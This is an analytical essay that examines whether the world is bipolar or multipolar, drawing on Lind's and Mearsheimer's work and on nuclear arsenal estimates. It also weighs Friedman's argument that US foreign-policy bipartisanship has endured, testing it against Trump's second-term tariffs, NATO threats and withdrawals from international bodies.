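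Lind also points to China's technology, including its lead in AI alongside the United States and its progress in making advanced chips despite American export controls. In late 2026 Chinese developers were making the best openly released AI models, some months behind the strongest American ones. Their dependence on foreign chips was more of a problem than Lind's account suggests. Many had been using Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that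 access completely.

### The case that there are three or more

In *War and International Politics* (2025), John Mearsheimer, a prominent theorist of great-power rivalry, also counts Russia as a great power. He dates multipolarity from about 2017, by which time he thinks China and Russia had both gained that status.

The journal printed replies a year later, in Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026). Rajesh Rajagopalan objected that Russia's economy had shrunk from about 11 per cent of America's in 1991 to about 7 per cent in 2024. He added that Russia's nuclear weapons could not explain a change in 2017, because Russia had possessed them all along. He thought US-Chinese bipolarity more likely. Mearsheimer answered that great-power status depends mainly on military strength. He counts a state as a great power if it could give the strongest state a serious conventional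 fight and has nuclear forces that would survive an attack.

Lind puts Russia at the low end of the normal range on the composite ratio and below it on both military measures. Her spending figure probably understates Russia's strength, because pay and prices are much lower there than in America, and she mentions this problem only for China. She also argues that a great power would have defeated Ukraine, but this is weak evidence because the United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan. Russia's economy is a better reason to doubt that it ranks with the United States and China.

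India meets the thresholds for GDP and personnel, but its composite ratio is only 6 per cent and its military spending is 8 or 10 per cent of America's (the article gives both figures). Lind thinks India's rise is the most likely route to a multipolar world, and she warns that a country's relative power can change quickly. China's composite ratio rose from 2 per cent in 1990 to the threshold of 8 per cent twelve years later. Germany and Japan already have large enough economies, but their military spending is 7 and 5 per cent of America's. In 2024 Lind called it highly unlikely that either would build up enough to qualify. By December 2025, after both had promised larger military budgets, she said only that the outcome was uncertain.

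Some people use "multipolar" more loosely. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, from an American think tank, notes that many world leaders say a multipolar era is arriving, and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has openly tried to hasten it. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind grants that middle powers have become more important, but replies that none of them is a great power on its own. Their share of world GDP rose from about 15 per cent in 1990 to 30 per cent in 2022, and their share of military spending from about 7 to 15 per cent. Her reply follows from the definition of polarity, but that definition also makes the number of poles a poor measure of how much the rest of the world can resist the great powers.

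### Alliances and nuclear weapons

One of Shlegeris's readers on LessWrong doubted that GDP and military spending could show that the world is bipolar. The reader thought the Soviet Union counted as a superpower because it held territory that made world domination seem possible, led a bloc of countries opposed to the United States, and matched the Americans in nuclear weapons, and that China does none of these things. Another reader replied that China is trying to build alliances through Belt and Road, its investment programme in poorer countries.

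Investment can buy influence, but it doesn't commit anyone to fight, and China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. The first reader has the stronger argument, although the American advantage is less secure than it was. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) names America's fraying relationships with its allies as one of two developments with a particularly notable effect on global security.

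The readers also disagreed about China's nuclear forces, which Lind's four measures leave out. She considers nuclear weapons useful to a great power but not enough to make one. The American arsenal is about six times the size of China's, not ten times, as the first reader claimed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and their companion survey, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. The ratio was about the same when the readers were arguing, since the Pentagon put China's total in the low 600s through 2024.

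The same reader argued that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes its arsenal "really just a large stockpile" and not a force ready to launch. This argument has some merit, because China keeps nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and his colleagues think that only about 34 may have been mounted in January 2026, though they call this estimate considerably uncertain. But according to SIPRI, China had by then loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north of the country.

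The reader was wrong to say that China has no significant submarine-launched missiles and to conclude from this that the United States could probably destroy much of China's arsenal with minimal losses. Kristensen and colleagues report that China has been refitting its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. The JL-2 it replaces could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. Some American officials say privately that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, though nobody has confirmed it.

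The second reader thought the difference in numbers mattered little, because China could already destroy every major American city more than twice over. A president who considered attacking China would have to worry that even a few missiles might survive. That worry is enough to deter an attack, but China does not have the parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which SIPRI calculates would still be about a quarter of the American stockpile.

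## Whether US foreign policy was once more bipartisan: Friedman's comparison

Jeffrey Friedman, Lind's colleague in Dartmouth's government department, asks whether the two main US parties still agree about how to use the country's strength. He concludes that they agree at least as much as they did under Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower, the presidents from 1945 to 1961. Shlegeris only lightly edits the article's abstract, so he offers no interpretation of his own.

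### Erosion or enlargement

Friedman argues against what he calls the erosion thesis, the view that the parties have steadily lost common ground on foreign policy since the early Cold War and that the United States has lost influence as a result.

The political scientists Kupchan and Trubowitz argued that bipartisanship had eroded in "Dead Center", which *International Security* published in 2007. They describe a bargain, dating from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, in which both parties supported American military power and cooperation with other countries. Their main evidence is congressional voting. Between 1941 and 1968, most Democrats and most Republicans voted the same way in nearly three out of four votes on foreign policy. Such agreement became less common after the Vietnam War and reached a postwar low in the mid-1990s. Republicans were turning against international cooperation,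 while many Democrats had become uneasy about military force. Kupchan and Trubowitz blame the end of the Soviet threat, which had given the parties a reason to cooperate, and changes at home such as growing inequality and the South's move to the Republicans.

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, is more concerned with the consequences of polarization. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, lists several in its summary of his article "The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy": presidents find it harder to win support for treaties and wars, the parties cannot agree on what went wrong after a failure, and other countries have less reason to trust a promise that the next administration may drop.

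Friedman calls his alternative the enlargement thesis. He identifies four aims that both parties supported under Truman and Eisenhower, which he calls the Truman-Eisenhower consensus: to keep enough military power to stop any rival from dominating the world's main economic regions, defend US allies against attack by other states, build trade networks, and work through international institutions. From the 1960s, presidents of both parties added much more, including the war in Vietnam, human rights, the spread of democracy and the rebuilding of Afghanistan. Friedman thinks the parties mostly fight over these additions and still share the original aims.

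Counting disputes can make bipartisanship seem to have eroded even on issues where the parties never agreed. For example, Democrats' efforts to cut carbon emissions have caused bitter fights, but Friedman points out that the two parties never agreed to spend heavily on climate change. A president could have reduced the conflict by doing less about the climate.

The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. Kupchan and Trubowitz count votes on foreign policy in general, so a new dispute lowers their measure of bipartisanship even if support for older commitments is unchanged. This makes their method a better guide to how much support a president can expect on new issues. Friedman compares votes on the same subject in different periods, which is a better way to test whether the parties have abandoned their old aims.

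### Then and now

Friedman counts an aim as part of the consensus if most voters and most leaders in both parties support it. He compares votes in Congress under Truman and Eisenhower with votes on similar bills from 2009 to 2024. He does the same with opinion polls, using an archive at Cornell University to find questions with similar wording. These are his main results:

| Aim | Measure | Truman and Eisenhower years | Recent |
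|---|---|---|---|
| Military power | Average House vote on defence budgets | 367–2 | 339–80 |
| Military power | Public wants spending raised / cut | 25% / 19% | 31% / 29% |
| Allies | Public supports joining NATO / keeping commitments to it | 74% | 79% |
| Allies | Public would send forces to defend Taiwan | 52% | 30% |
| Trade | Public wants barriers lowered / raised | 36% / 22% | 63% / 29% |
| Trade | Average tariff | 7.2% (1961) | 3.0% |
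| Institutions | US memberships | 61 | 89 |
| Institutions | Public thinks the UN does a good job | 57% | 36% |

Most of these figures support Friedman, but some support him less than they seem to. Defence budgets easily meet his definition of consensus, because eighty opponents in the House are too few to include most of either party. But the share of members voting no rose from under 1 per cent to 19 per cent, and his definition doesn't distinguish near-unanimity from a comfortable majority.

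The defence budget is about 70 per cent larger than in 1961 after inflation, although it has fallen from roughly 9 to 3 per cent of GDP. Friedman sets aside the share of GDP because it measures the burden on the economy rather than military strength. South Sudan, for example, spends an unusually large share of its GDP on defence and is still weak. Friedman is right about strength, but his question is about political support, and the share of GDP is a better measure of how much Americans are willing to give up for military superiority.

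The rise in support for freer trade is also smaller than it looks. In the early polls, 42 per cent of people chose neither higher nor lower barriers, compared with 8 per cent in the recent ones. Among those who did choose, support for lower barriers rose only from 62 to 68 per cent.

Most of the polling averages combine both parties' voters, so they show whether an aim is popular but not whether it is bipartisan. Where Friedman separates the parties, he finds majorities in both. In 2023, 92 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain or increase the US commitment to NATO.

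### What the parties argue about

Friedman also looks at the parties' election platforms from 2004 to 2020, using a Berlin research group's classification of every policy statement in them. The group classed 113 statements as critical of military power. Of these, 45 criticise the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, 26 call for more diplomacy, and 29 are about other matters, such as the Guantánamo Bay prison. Only 13 plausibly favour reducing American military power, and none proposes large cuts. Similarly, only three of 59 statements classed as protectionist directly criticise existing trade deals. Of 49 that criticise the UN and similar bodies, 27 oppose environmental programmes or treaties that the United States had never joined.

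This is good evidence about what recent disputes were about, but it can't show a change since the 1950s, because the annotated platforms begin in 2004. It is also weak evidence about the Republicans under Donald Trump, because the party wrote no new platform in 2020 and kept the one from 2016, the year it first nominated him.

The historical part of the argument is stronger. Friedman shows that the early Cold War was far less harmonious than its reputation suggests. Truman wanted an International Trade Organization with powers much like those of today's World Trade Organization, but Congress refused to approve it. Eisenhower proposed a similar body and also failed, and average tariffs rose during his presidency. Many senators also feared that UN treaties would bring socialism and racial desegregation to the United States. Sixty-four of them sponsored the Bricker amendment, which would have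 changed the Constitution to limit the president's power to make international agreements. Eisenhower tried to stop it by promising not to join any new UN treaties on economic and social matters, but a version still came within one vote of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate.

Friedman mainly compares Iraq and Afghanistan with Korea. In 1950, 78 per cent of Americans approved of defending South Korea. Truman then invaded the North, China entered the war, and by 1952 only 35 per cent thought the war had been worth fighting. About as many said the same of Iraq in 2008 (33 per cent) and Afghanistan in 2021 (35 per cent). Friedman concludes that Americans were always divided over wars to change other countries' governments. But they may simply dislike long and costly wars, whatever the aim, and one war from the 1950s isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

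### Taiwan, the UN and Ukraine

Support for sending forces to defend Taiwan has fallen by 22 percentage points, which is the clearest evidence against Friedman in his own data. Friedman replies that pollsters asked the question in the 1950s during crises over Taiwan, when fear of China was unusually high. He adds that support has recently recovered, reaching 62 per cent in a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

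The first reply is plausible, but the second appears to rest on a different question. In the Council's 2022 results, 62 per cent supported using the US Navy to stop a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, but only 40 per cent supported sending troops. Friedman would have done better to point out that the United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955 until 1980 and has none now, so Americans may be less willing to fight for Taiwan without being less willing to fight for allies.

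The share of Americans who think the UN does a poor job has also risen, from 28 to 58 per cent, and Republicans are about twice as likely as Democrats to view it negatively. Friedman attributes the friction to the UN's growing economic and social agenda, which developing countries promoted after they gained independence and joined. The platforms are evidence that politicians object to this agenda. But pollsters asked only whether the UN is doing a good job, so the public could equally be disappointed with its record on war and peace, its original purpose.

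Friedman concedes that the parties probably disagree most about helping allies and other countries resist invasion. In April 2024, 112 of 218 House Republicans voted against further aid to Ukraine. He places this dispute outside the old consensus because Ukraine is not a treaty ally and neither Truman nor Eisenhower took responsibility for defending Eastern Europe. But he treats the defence of South Korea as consistent with the consensus, though South Korea was not a treaty ally in 1950 either. If he can exclude each new dispute from the consensus's original aims, almost no disagreement could count as erosion of the consensus.

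Friedman also admits that his design cannot rule out a peak of agreement between the two periods. He thinks the most likely time was after the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when both parties supported larger alliances, more trade and military interventions. If so, the parties have lost common ground since then, even though they agree as much as they did in 1955. He answers that people who believe bipartisanship has eroded usually place its peak in the early Cold War, so that is the fair period to test. This answer is enough to refute the usual view, but it does not refute a claim that the decline began later. Econbrowser's *The New Political Economy of U.S. Trade*, a guest essay on an economics blog, makes roughly that claim about trade. It describes a centrist consensus that lasted from the 1940s until the 2016 election, when candidates in both parties campaigned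 against trade.

### Trump's second term

Friedman's article went to press before Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs. In it, Friedman warned that Trump, if elected, might renounce NATO or raise tariffs significantly, but he attributed these positions to Trump's "idiosyncratic beliefs" rather than to a division between the parties.

According to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated February 3, 2026)* (2026), the average US tariff rate rose from 2.3 per cent in January 2025 to 10.5 per cent in November. That is well above Friedman's figure of 7.2 per cent for 1961, when Eisenhower left office. The two figures can fairly be compared because both use data from the same government agency.

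The Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs in February 2026 (McClelland and Wong 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*). The economist Paul Krugman puts the rate in late November at about 7 per cent (Krugman 2026, *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*). The Tax Foundation, a conservative-leaning research group, puts it at 12 per cent and expects another round of tariffs to push it back towards its earlier level of over 14 per cent (Rainey 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). Krugman mentions exemptions and workarounds that reduce what importers pay, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Even by Krugman's lower estimate, tariffs are back at about their 1961 level.

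Friedman writes in a footnote that nothing in either party's 2024 platform appears to contradict the consensus. That is hard to defend on trade, because the Republican platform itself promised "baseline Tariffs" on foreign-made goods. It named no rate, but Trump was already campaigning for 10 per cent on all imports, which Friedman writes would raise tariffs above their level at the end of Eisenhower's presidency. The footnote's claim is more plausible on defence and alliances, both of which the platform promised to strengthen.

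Republicans in Congress mostly went along with the tariffs. On 30 October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the national emergency that Trump had used to justify his worldwide tariffs, with only four Republicans in favour. Republican leaders in the House used procedural rules to prevent similar votes there for months. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, with six Republicans in favour. Friedman's definition of consensus requires most leaders in both parties to support an aim, so trade no longer meets that definition if these votes reflect what Republicans want.

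Public opinion on trade is less clear. Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist at Duke University, reports in *Why 'America First' Has Prevailed* that 79 per cent of Americans think international trade is good for the economy. But the German Marshall Fund's *US Public Opinion on Foreign Policy, Trade, and President Donald Trump’s Performance* (2025) found that Americans in general do not believe trade is good for the country. The Reagan Institute (2026) found 46 per cent in favour of tariffs as a tool of foreign policy and 50 per cent against. People can like trade in general and still want their government to use tariffs as a threat, so Friedman's polls on trade may have missed support for what Trump later did.

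NATO is a better case for Friedman. Trump has threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, and said in April 2026 that he was considering leaving the alliance. The Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Thom Tillis objected publicly, while their colleague Rand Paul supported him, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). A 2023 law bars a president from withdrawing without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. In December 2025 Congress also passed a defence bill that restricts large cuts to American forces in Europe, by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. Those margins are narrower than Friedman's recent averages, but most members of both parties voted for the bill.

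Voters still support NATO too, though less than before. In June 2026, 68 per cent wanted to maintain or increase the American commitment, the lowest share since 1998, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026). Support was 86 per cent among Democrats and 55 per cent among Republicans. The Republican figure had fallen by 13 points since the 2023 survey that Friedman cites. There is still a consensus by his definition, because a majority of Republicans support the commitment, but a similar fall would take their support below half.

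Trump has also withdrawn from international institutions on a scale that was not foreseeable from Friedman's total of 89 memberships. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and has announced that it will leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Trump also ordered withdrawal that month from 66 other bodies, including the UN's main climate treaty. That treaty dates from 1992 and fits Friedman's account of later additions. But the United States joined the World Health Organization and UNESCO under Truman, so leaving them is harder to explain as a retreat from an enlarged agenda. Friedman notes that Ronald Reagan also left UNESCO, so Trump is not the first Republican president to reject part of the original arrangement.

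### When a party follows its president

Friedman's measures detect opposition in Congress better than they detect a change of course by a president. In the 1950s the main threat to the consensus came from legislators such as Bricker, so counting their votes was a sensible way to measure it. Today a president can raise tariffs, leave many international bodies or make allies doubt American promises without asking Congress. Votes show a party's disagreement only if its members will publicly oppose their own president.

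The consensus mattered because it kept policy steady from one president to the next, which private agreement does not do. Some Republicans who voted to keep the tariffs may privately prefer free trade and fear losing their seats, in which case Friedman could say that their views have not changed, but their votes still kept the tariffs in place. Since 2025, America's allies have largely been in the position Schultz worried about, relying on promises that the next administration may drop.

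Polls have a similar weakness, since questions about NATO or trade don't measure the appeal of "America First", Trump's slogan for his foreign policy. Jentleson argues that the slogan appeals to people who disagree with many of Trump's individual policies. It promises to restore a time when the United States could keep apart from the world or dominate it.

Friedman made a related point in November 2025, when he contributed to *‘Reckless Peacemaker’*, a discussion by Guyer, Payne and colleagues of a new survey on Trump's foreign policy. He argued that voters' policy preferences have relatively little effect on how they vote, because they care more about whether a president seems strong and tough. He did not discuss his 2024 article, but this argument weakens its conclusion that the old agenda is as viable as it was in the 1950s, because a commitment's popularity does little to protect it if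 voters rarely punish presidents for abandoning it.

Kupchan and Trubowitz (2025), in *A Middle Way for American Foreign Policy*, argue that neither overreach nor retreat can win support at home. Their point about overreach is close to Friedman's, and if they are right about retreat, Trump's policies may not last. The November 2026 midterms gave some support to their view of retreat. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, and exit polls showed deep dissatisfaction with tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026). But voters may have been angry about prices rather than defending open trade on principle. Trump announced the next round of tariffs about three weeks after the midterms.
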